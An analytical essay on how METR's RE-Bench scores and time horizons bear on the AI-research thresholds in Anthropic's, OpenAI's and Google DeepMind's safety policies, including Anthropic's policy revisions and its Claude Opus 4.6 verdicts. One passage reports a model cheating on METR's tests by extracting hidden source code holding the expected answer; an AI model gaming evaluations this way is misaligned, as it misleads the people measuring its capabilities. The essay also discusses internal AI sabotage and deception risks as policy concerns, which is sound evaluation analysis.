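# How one AI autonomy score supports different verdicts under the research-automation thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

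## What RE-Bench and time horizons measure, and what a threshold asks

In a frontier safety policy, an AI developer sets out in advance how it will respond as its models grow more capable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish one. These policies center on thresholds, which are levels of capability or effect at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or further review. Some thresholds concern biological weapons or cyberattacks. Others concern AI research, and are reached when models automate the work of building better models or greatly speed it up. The worry is that a company whose models do its research could make years of progress in months, with little time for anyone to check the results.

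When developers finish a new model, they publish a verdict on whether it has reached their thresholds. For AI research, much of the evidence comes from two measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own. RE-Bench compares AI systems with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

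Two people can accept the same score and reach opposite verdicts. Suppose a new model succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person twelve hours. One reader works under a policy whose threshold is a model that can take over a junior researcher's job. This reader decides that the model falls short, because the job includes picking up a team's unwritten habits and requires being right more than half the time. Another reader works under a policy whose threshold is a model that helps each researcher as much as a capable assistant would. This reader decides that the model meets the threshold, because an assistant who fails at half of the hard tasks can still save colleagues days of work. Both understand the score correctly, but each also relies on a premise that isn't part of it. A premise that links a score to a verdict in this way is a bridging assumption.

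A verdict can rule a threshold out, rule it in, or leave the question open when the evidence supports neither. Ruling it out means showing that the model is clearly below the threshold. One poor result may be enough, because a model that fails an easy test of a skill the job requires cannot do the job. It takes much more to show that the model has reached the threshold, since a good result on the same test doesn't show that the model can do everything else the job requires.

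METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, is an example of a rule-out argument. METR extrapolated the trend in capabilities to look for an upper limit on the risk from further development. Its assessment covered the next six months, provided the trend did not break, which is another bridging assumption. For biological weapons, developers have already acted when a dangerous capability had been neither shown nor ruled out. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with extra safeguards after it failed to rule out that they could help someone build such a weapon, although nobody had shown that they could.

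### RE-Bench

Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR built RE-Bench in 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts under equal conditions. An agent is a model with tools, such as a command line, that works through many steps without a person guiding it. Each of the seven tasks starts from a working solution, which the human or agent tries to improve. Results are judged by how good they are rather than as correct or incorrect.

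Raw results come in different units from task to task, so Wijk and colleagues put them on a common scale. The starting solution scores 0, and the reference solution, which the task's author wrote, scores 1. A result halfway between them scores 0.5, and a result better than the reference solution scores more than 1.

RE-Bench sets wall-clock budgets of up to eight hours (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). For longer totals, Wijk and colleagues pooled separate attempts and counted the best. The best agents of 2024 outscored human experts with two hours per task, but the experts gained more from extra time and outscored the agents with a total of 32 hours.

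Those agents ran on models that are now several generations old, but the reversal still matters for reading RE-Bench results today. Whether agents beat experts depended on the time budget, and a threshold about a researcher's job has no such limit of two or 32 hours, since the job runs for months. The tasks also give every participant a problem and a score to improve, while researchers mostly have to find both themselves.

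### The time horizon

A RE-Bench score can't be converted into a score on any other test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed human working time as a common unit. Its suite held 170 tasks: the seven from RE-Bench, 97 from a METR collection of software tasks called HCAST, and 66 new ones that take a person between one and 30 seconds. One task, which takes just under an hour, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

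METR measured how long the tasks take by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt them. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of its successful attempts' times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. For 21 tasks, METR had no human attempts to use and relied on researchers' estimates.

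The agents then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues scored every attempt as a success or a failure. RE-Bench's seven tasks have no natural pass mark, so Kwa and colleagues rated them all at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours. An attempt that barely beats this average counts the same as one that doubles it. A developer that reports both a RE-Bench score and a time horizon is therefore reporting partly overlapping evidence, and the time horizon leaves out much of the RE-Bench detail.

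Last comes the curve. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the human time for the task, *h* the model's 50% horizon, and *β* the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. The symbol *σ* stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time.

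Take a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a steepness of 0.6, using base-2 logarithms so that each doubling of task length is one step. A one-hour task is one step easier than the horizon, and the curve gives a 65% chance of success. The chance drops to 35% for a four-hour task, which is one step harder, and to 23% for an eight-hour task. The 80% horizon, where the curve passes through 80%, is about 2.3 steps below two hours, at roughly 24 minutes. The same model therefore has a horizon of two hours or 24 minutes, depending on whether the reader requires a 50% or 80% chance of success. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

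In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the longest time horizon, at about 110 minutes. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and horizons doubled roughly every seven months in between.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds, on average, on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. It doesn't measure how long the model works, since agents usually finish much faster than people on tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, then rated at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

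In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which kept the same method but changed the tasks and the testing software. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53, mostly to fix tasks that were confusing or easy to game (METR, 2026). It also moved its tests from in-house software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, which made little difference to the results.

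| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed with real people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (50% horizon) | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

The revision raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by more than an hour, although the model itself had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the different tasks and to random noise, and most of the new figures fall within the old margins of error. Those margins were wide. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate before the revision and 2.3 times after it. The row on human timing deserves as much attention as the doubling times, because METR more than doubled its number of long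 tasks, but the human times for 26 of the 31 are estimates.

### Why the measurement has become harder

A test can separate models only while they score somewhere in the middle. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that a bad model and a terrible one both get 0%, and a good model and a superb one both get 100%. A test is saturated when models score at the upper end. Within weeks of the January revision, METR (2026) described the enlarged time-horizon suite as nearly saturated in its February progress report.

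Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted in January that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, was reporting about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from less than one working day to more than eight. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to measure above 16 hours, to its published chart, along with a warning that measurements in that range are unreliable. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported METR's view that the task suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the current best ones, but not precisely enough for comparisons and extrapolations.

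Once a model saturates a test by passing nearly everything, a developer can no longer use that test to rule a threshold out, because that requires a test on which the model falls short. The high score still doesn't rule the threshold in, because the test is easier than the job. As models improve, more of them get scores that don't settle the question, and the verdict depends on other evidence or on the threshold's wording.

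The analyst's choices also affect horizon estimates more when models succeed at nearly all the tasks. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in regularization, a setting that limits how extreme a fitted curve can be. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. A year earlier, when models still failed many tasks, Kwa and colleagues had found that this kind of choice had little effect on the long-run trend.

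The human completion times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), tests how much this uncertainty affects the results. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 up or down. METR takes its times only from successful attempts, and accounting for failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is reassuring for forecasting but helps much less in judging whether a model has reached a threshold, because that depends on how capable the model is now.

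Equal multiples of the time horizon don't represent equal gains in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. In the refit, difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

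In June, METR (2026) began to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat by exploiting the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same agent setup. The measured horizon varies with whether an evaluator counts such a run as a failure or argues that a model clever enough to find the exploit might have solved the task honestly.

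METR's fullest response, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on 20 November 2026. It reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities still improve exponentially, but the difficulty lies with work that no program can check. Developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a computer can confirm a solution, and that training is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue.

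METR therefore added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Yet METR also rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are consistent only if the bar is lower than being useful to METR's own staff, so applying the phrase to a safety threshold requires knowing which bar it refers to. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this sort of work to remain hard to establish.

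There is disagreement about how far results on easy-to-check tasks overstate performance on other tasks. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to estimate the gap by converting models' scores on a general capability index into METR-style horizons and comparing them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the converted horizons are extrapolations of a kind that Naam criticizes. Even a gap a quarter of that size would reduce a horizon of a full working day to about an hour.

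### Substitution, assistance and acceleration

The thresholds are worded in three broad ways. Some use a substitution clause, which depends on whether a model can do the work of a given researcher or team. Anthropic's earlier threshold, which referred to an entry-level remote researcher, was of this kind, as is Google DeepMind's automation level.

To apply such a clause, an evaluator first has to decide whose working time the hours measure. METR's contractors are new to the tasks they do. When Kwa and colleagues gave agents real jobs from METR's own code, contractors needed five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' success matched what the contractors' times would predict. At that ratio, ten hours of contractor work might take an insider between half an hour and two hours. The evaluator also has to decide how reliable a replacement must be and whether the test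 tasks resemble the job. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate jobs, since most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

Kwa and colleagues linked time horizons to employees' work by singling out a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They chose it partly because new hires begin to be productive after about a month, and a model with that horizon might learn the context of a job as a new hire does. That assumption is debatable, and 167 hours is ten times the length beyond which METR calls its own measurements unreliable.

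A model meets an assistance clause if it helps researchers as much as a given human assistant would. OpenAI's High level is the main example. A 50% success rate may be enough to meet such a clause. Suppose a task takes a researcher eight hours by hand, and explaining it to the model and checking the result takes half an hour. If the model succeeds half the time, the researcher spends four and a half hours on average, which saves nearly half the work. If explaining and checking take four hours, the average is eight hours and the model saves no time. The model's time horizon is the same in both cases. Neither RE-Bench nor the time horizon includes the time a researcher would spend checking, because in both the agent works alone and a program marks the result. An evaluator would need to observe researchers working with the model and estimate how much the imagined human assistant would have contributed.

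An acceleration clause concerns how much faster AI progress as a whole has become. Google DeepMind has an acceleration level, and Anthropic now uses such a clause too. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's clause has two conditions. Progress must be running, or Anthropic must expect it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation by AI must be a plausible cause.

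No test of a single model can establish either condition. Making researchers faster at some tasks speeds up overall progress by less. If half the time on a ten-week project goes into code and a model makes that half ten times faster, the project still takes five and a half weeks, which is about 1.8 times the old speed. The gain is even smaller when experiments have to wait for computer chips. An evaluator also needs a record of past progress for comparison and a way to separate AI's contribution from that of more chips or staff.

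METR has started to examine this question directly. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) assessed whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. The evidence included performance on a cut-down version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR worked from evidence inside the company. Anthropic redacted most of the material METR had found most informative, and even the people who saw the redacted material could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

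## Anthropic's threshold: from an entry-level researcher to a doubled pace of progress

Anthropic sets its threshold for AI research in its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The current wording, which includes the acceleration clause, is the fifth. Over the five wordings, Anthropic has changed both what a model must do to reach the threshold and what the company must do once a model reaches it.

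Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 had no threshold for research automation. Version 2.0, from October 2024, added one. A model reached it if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It also reached it if it could make effective scaling dramatically faster (Anthropic, 2024). Effective scaling is growth in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If a new method trains an equally good model on half the chips, effective compute has doubled.

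The entry-level test is much easier to meet than the acceleration test. New hires do a small part of a company's research, so a model that replaces them might barely change the company's overall pace. Yet Anthropic required the same minimum safeguard for both, the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic added that it expected to need stronger security, especially if the acceleration was dramatic.

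Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1*, in effect from March 2025, separated the entry-level researcher test (AI R&D-4) from the dramatic acceleration test (AI R&D-5). For AI R&D-4, Anthropic kept the ASL-3 Security Standard and promised an "affirmative case". This written argument would identify the main risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend and explain how the company had reduced those risks. AI R&D-5 required a similar case and at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which would have to keep out state-level attackers.

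Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also sets a numerical test for AI R&D-5, which is whether the effective compute of the world's most capable model grows as much in one year as it did in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year by multiplying 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training run. Two years of growth at that rate would be 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

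The last of those factors is an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. The doubled year would come to about 550-fold if the true figure were 2 and about 2,200-fold if it were 4, so a plausible disagreement about this one input changes the threshold by a factor of four.

### Four words in the entry-level clause

AI R&D-4 was the relevant threshold in 2025 because it was the next one Anthropic's models could reach. It concerns whether a model can replace an entry-level researcher, and its wording is narrower than it first appears.

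The hardest requirement to meet is that the model "fully" automate the work. A model that does 19 of a researcher's 20 kinds of work saves most of the labor, but someone still has to do the twentieth. The model also has to be reliable over many steps. If it gets each step of a ten-step project right 80% of the time, and neither it nor anyone else catches the mistakes, it completes about 11% of such projects. At 99% per step, it completes about 90%. A benchmark of separate tasks can therefore rule out full automation but cannot establish it.

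"Entry-level" sets the human standard, and a benchmark is more useful here, provided that the right people take it. The professionals who were timed on METR's tasks were well past entry level, so a model that matches them has arguably passed a beginner. But companies hire junior staff partly for what they will be able to do after some months, and Anthropic never specified whether the model had to match a new hire or someone with several months' experience.

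"Remote-only" makes the clause easier to meet because it excludes work that requires being physically present. What remains is work done through a computer, which is also all that RE-Bench and the time-horizon tasks contain. But remote colleagues also ask questions, notice when a request makes no sense and change course after a conversation. The agents in both tests work alone, so their scores measure almost none of these skills.

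No public benchmark can test the remaining phrase in the threshold, "at Anthropic", because the job involves the company's own code, unpublished methods and unwritten habits. The gap in speed between METR's contractors and the people who maintain its code gives an idea of how much such knowledge can matter. Anthropic can build private tests from its own work or ask its researchers, but outsiders then have to rely on what it publishes.

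The phrase also makes the test depend on a job that changes. Once researchers hand their routine coding to a model, the company has less reason to hire juniors for it, and the entry-level job becomes whatever the model does badly. A model could therefore improve for years without fully automating the job. An evaluator can avoid this by defining the job as it stood on a particular date, but the policy doesn't specify one.

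### Ruling the clause out in 2025

Anthropic built its procedure around poor results because only a poor result could settle the question. It set an easier checkpoint, the ability to perform a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic considered both AI R&D levels ruled out for a model that had not reached this checkpoint. Once a model had reached it, Anthropic would have to test for the levels themselves. The company promised to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently below it.

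Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and did not find that either had reached AI R&D-4. It applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 that May because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. Opus 4 therefore already had the security standard that AI R&D-4 required, and a finding that it had reached the threshold would mainly have added the requirement for an affirmative case.

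By Opus 4.5, the checkpoint had become a weak basis for ruling out the threshold. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at roughly five hours on both versions of its suite, well inside the checkpoint's range of two to eight hours. Whether the model had reached the checkpoint depends on the required success rate, which the policy does not specify. If its 80% horizon was shorter by the ratio that Kwa and colleagues had found for earlier models, it was between about 50 and 80 minutes, which is below the range. On these estimates, Opus 4.5 had reached the checkpoint at a 50% success rate but not at 80%.

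In February 2026, when Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was also below AI R&D-4, it repeated a warning it had given with Opus 4.5 that confidently ruling out the level was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". At the launch of Opus 4.5, it had also promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Such a report covers much of what the affirmative case would have covered, so Anthropic committed itself to a good part of what reaching the threshold would have required while still judging that its models were below it. This was a cautious response to weak evidence, but it makes the published verdict less informative about how close Anthropic thought its models were to the threshold.

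### The February 2026 rewrite

Two weeks after that update, Anthropic replaced both levels. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), AI systems reach the threshold if they can do all the work of "large, top-tier teams" of researchers or dramatically speed it up. The threshold applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. Anthropic currently tests only for AI research. As a working test, it asked whether a model could fit two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

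In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this was the old AI R&D-5 with a new introduction. Anthropic had removed the lower level and kept the upper one, so a model that could take over every junior researcher's job would no longer reach any AI research threshold unless it also doubled the pace of progress.

Finding that a model had crossed the threshold now had different consequences too. Anthropic recommended that the whole industry secure itself against state-level attackers, but would not promise to do so alone. On its own, it planned to run ambitious security research projects, keep central records of all critical AI development work, systematically check its models' behavior and publish Risk Reports. If it withheld important parts of a report on a model above the threshold, it would have to show them to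 an outside reviewer.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Anthropic (2026) had found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it anticipated. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company had no decisive way to tell whether they had passed it. In biology, its main example, models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Governments had also been slow to act, and some of the safeguards for higher levels looked impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research institute, describes the highest level in its scheme for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

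Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, explained in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that declaring AI R&D-5 crossed would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, greatly harming the company with little visible benefit to the public. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but wanted to remove the pressure before it led to any. On this view, a company will assess its models more honestly when an unwelcome finding does it less harm.

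The argument about pressure gives little support to the new wording, because it concerns what Anthropic must do once a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic could have softened those requirements for AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 without deleting either threshold. The argument about ambiguity is stronger, since the entry-level clause was ambiguous, as the case of Opus 4.5 shows. But a doubled pace of progress is no easier to measure than the ability to do a junior researcher's job, and is probably harder. The new wording made verdicts clearer in early 2026 mostly because models were further from the new threshold than from the old one.

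Critics, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, objected to that distance. In a commentary on the new policy (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*), Mowshowitz wanted another threshold between what Claude Opus 4.6 could do and a doubling. Mowshowitz had asked AI models to guess how much Opus 4.6 would have sped up progress. Opus 4.6 guessed about 9%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro guessed about 30%. Such guesses are poor evidence, and Mowshowitz expected the true figure to be higher. Still, the threshold requires a 100% speedup, and under the new policy a company could achieve most of that without reaching any threshold for AI research.

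Anthropic largely conceded this. Its policy says it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards. The July version keeps that sentence but adds no such threshold. Karnofsky agreed that the threshold for compulsory outside review should ideally be lower, and said that a lack of time was part of the reason it wasn't. He also said Anthropic was aiming for regular outside reviews well before they became compulsory.

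Williams and Freund noticed that when Anthropic dropped AI R&D-4, it also dropped its promise to make an affirmative case. Anthropic now only recommends that developers make a "strong argument" at the higher threshold. They also worried that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own work. Still, they came to think better of the rewrite as they studied it, because the Risk Reports cover models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to go ahead.

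The policy's history partly answers the complaint about the affirmative case. According to a note in version 2.2, the danger behind AI R&D-4 was mostly sabotage by AI systems working inside the company, rather than theft of their weights. Version 3.0 has a separate category for this danger, which applies when a company relies heavily on AI systems that have wide access and some capacity for deception. A model can meet that description long before it can replace an entry-level researcher, so the new trigger may come earlier for sabotage than the entry-level clause would have. It also fits the danger better. Anthropic's promise is weaker, though, because the company expects to be able to argue that sabotage is unlikely but does not guarantee that it will be able to.

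Mowshowitz also objected to what Anthropic would do once a model met the threshold. The planned safeguards protect against theft, misuse and dangerous goals that a model already has. They don't address the main reason for the threshold, which is that capabilities might start to grow faster than anyone can check. Anthropic does recommend very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind safety assessments. But it commits to delaying its own work only if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all its close competitors can show strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Mowshowitz thought the most likely situation was a close race against a rival with weaker safeguards, where neither condition would hold.

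The angriest dispute was over whether Anthropic had broken a promise. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, one critic recalled more than a dozen times when employees had described the policy as binding, including an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended it as a clear commitment to pause under stated conditions. Hubinger replied that his earlier remark was about whether the old text made its conditions clear, which he said it did, and that whether the text could be changed was a separate matter. The critic answered that people who can rewrite a commitment at will haven't committed to anything.

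Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a binding promise, but pointed out that the old policy had always allowed for revision and for the possibility that competitors would not follow. He added that this revision had taken about a year of effort, so Anthropic was hardly rewriting the policy at will. The text of version 2.0 partly supports both sides. It opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it also contained an escape clause in a footnote. A "below the threshold" verdict therefore has to be read together with the version of the policy in force when it was issued.

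### The two tests now in force

The current tests date from April 2026. Readers had noticed that fitting two years of progress into one could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopted the first meaning and stated two ways to reach the threshold. Anthropic described the update as a clarification, though its change log refers to "some substantive changes". Versions 3.2 and 3.3 did not change the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, revised the second test.

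The first test, like the entry-level clause in AI R&D-4, is about substitution, but on a much larger scale. Anthropic's models would have to be able to "fully substitute" for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost the company $100 million a year, models that could do all of their work would qualify at up to $500 million a year. The entry-level clause had no cost limit. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the cost includes the chips for the models' experiments or only the chips for running the models, and in AI research the difference could be large.

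The threshold still includes the word "fully", which now applies to the most senior researchers as well as the newest. If Anthropic's best researchers do even one important thing that its models cannot, the threshold is not met.

The second test, the acceleration clause, has three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities. Automated research must plausibly be a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff, more chips or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also make even greater acceleration seem likely if it continues, a condition that summaries of the clause tend to leave out.

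A footnote explains what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that effective compute grows 9-fold. Twice the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, and the growth is then 9 × 9, or 81-fold. In general, if effective compute normally grows by a factor *G* in a year and progress runs at *s* times its normal speed, the year's growth is

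$$G^{s}$$

If *G* is 9, a speed of 1.5 gives 27-fold growth and a speed of 2 gives 81-fold. Someone who doubled the 9 would look for 18-fold growth and conclude that the threshold was met at a speed of about 1.3.

The footnote also warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress. To extend the example, suppose that computing power still only triples, since AI that helps researchers doesn't manufacture chips, at least not at first. To reach 81-fold, algorithms would then have to become 27 times as efficient in one year instead of three times, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. If some of the extra effort is also wasted because researchers get in each other's way or wait for experiments, their effective work would have to more than triple. A model that staff say has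 doubled their output is therefore well short of the threshold.

Doubling also needs a normal rate to start from, and this is what Anthropic has changed most often.

| Version | Progress must run at twice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025, AI R&D-5) | The average rate from early 2018 to early 2024 | The model is able to cause the acceleration |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | The rate of 2018 to 2024 | A model could bring it about |
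| 3.1 (April 2026) | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | Automation is a plausible, substantial cause, and the trend *could* lead to more acceleration |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | That expected rate, and also the fastest extended rate observed before AI helped significantly | As in 3.1, but more acceleration *seems likely* |

The July revision addressed a case that had come up in discussion. Suppose that progress used to be 9-fold a year, that a chip shortage would have cut it to 3-fold, and that AI tools have brought it back to 9-fold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without the tools, because two years of 3-fold progress multiply to 9-fold. Version 3.1 could have counted this as a doubling, even though the observed pace had not changed. Anthropic decided that such a case should not count, because whatever was holding progress back might continue to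 do so, and the threshold is meant to catch the beginning of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. Under version 3.4, progress in this example would have to reach 81-fold a year, twice the old pace.

The past rate of progress used for comparison must be the fastest one that lasted at least three model generations, so a single unusually large jump between two models can't set the standard. The evaluator has to choose these generations from the period before AI contributed significantly to research. Older wordings of the threshold named the years, but the current one doesn't. Because AI's share of the work grew gradually, one evaluator might end the period in 2023 and another in 2025. If progress was faster in the later years, the second evaluator will set a higher bar.

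The July wording can only be harder to meet than April's, because progress must now be double both rates and "seems likely" is stricter than "could". The clause is still lenient about cause. Automation need only be a plausible explanation, so an evaluator could be quite unsure why progress had doubled and still have to answer yes.

The word "expect" loosens the threshold further, because a doubling need not have happened yet and no current model has to be capable of producing one. According to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based its November 2026 announcement that it had met the threshold on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A high score on RE-Bench or a long time horizon can inform such a forecast, but the evaluator must also estimate how much the next models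 will improve and how much that improvement will speed up research.

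## Claude Opus 4.6 judged under two wordings

In February 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 twice. At launch it used the entry-level clause, AI R&D-4. Later that month, after rewriting its policy, it used the new clause about large, top-tier teams. Nearly all the evidence was the same both times, so the verdicts differ mostly because the wording changed.

### The verdict at launch

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which describes the model and the tests run on it, reports results on two sets of private research tasks. A poor score on these tasks would have helped rule out the AI R&D-4 threshold. In one set, a model has to improve machine-learning code. One of these tasks is to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on an AI chip. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about eight hours for a 200-fold speedup and 40 hours for a 300-fold one.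 Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold with the standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) and 427-fold with an experimental one. The other set contains scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. A score below 0.6 would have ruled the threshold out. Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, and Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604.

Opus 4.6 still failed a few tests. When it had to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, it passed 66% of the harder checks, short of the 90% pass mark, which Anthropic equates to about 40 hours of human work. It also solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software bugs. The pass mark was 22.5 on that test, which was meant to show whether a model had reached the checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour tasks. Anthropic could have cited these failures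 alone, but it described its automated tests as mostly saturated and did not rely on them. That was sensible, since missing a pass mark by about one problem in 45 is weak evidence.

METR's time horizon of about 12 hours for the model supports that decision. If the model's 80% horizon was shorter by the usual ratio, it would be two or three hours. Opus 4.6, unlike Opus 4.5, would then have reached at least the bottom of the checkpoint's range at an 80% success rate too.

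That left a staff survey as the main evidence. Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this one included other staff. Eleven said a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

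Several of those last five had given inconsistent answers. Some doubted, for example, that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The published result was zero out of 16.

The employees also said the model couldn't manage a vague week-long project by itself or weigh the company's priorities, and that it had trouble revising a plan when new information came in. Some thought it had enough "raw power" for the job but not the judgment. They estimated that it increased their output by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. The entry-level clause doesn't use that number, since a model can double everyone's output without being able to do anyone's whole job.

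Anthropic's best evidence under this clause took up only a few lines. It looked at how its staff used the model and found a significant number of real research tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Because the clause includes the word "fully", such failures are more direct evidence than an opinion poll. But Anthropic gave no count or examples.

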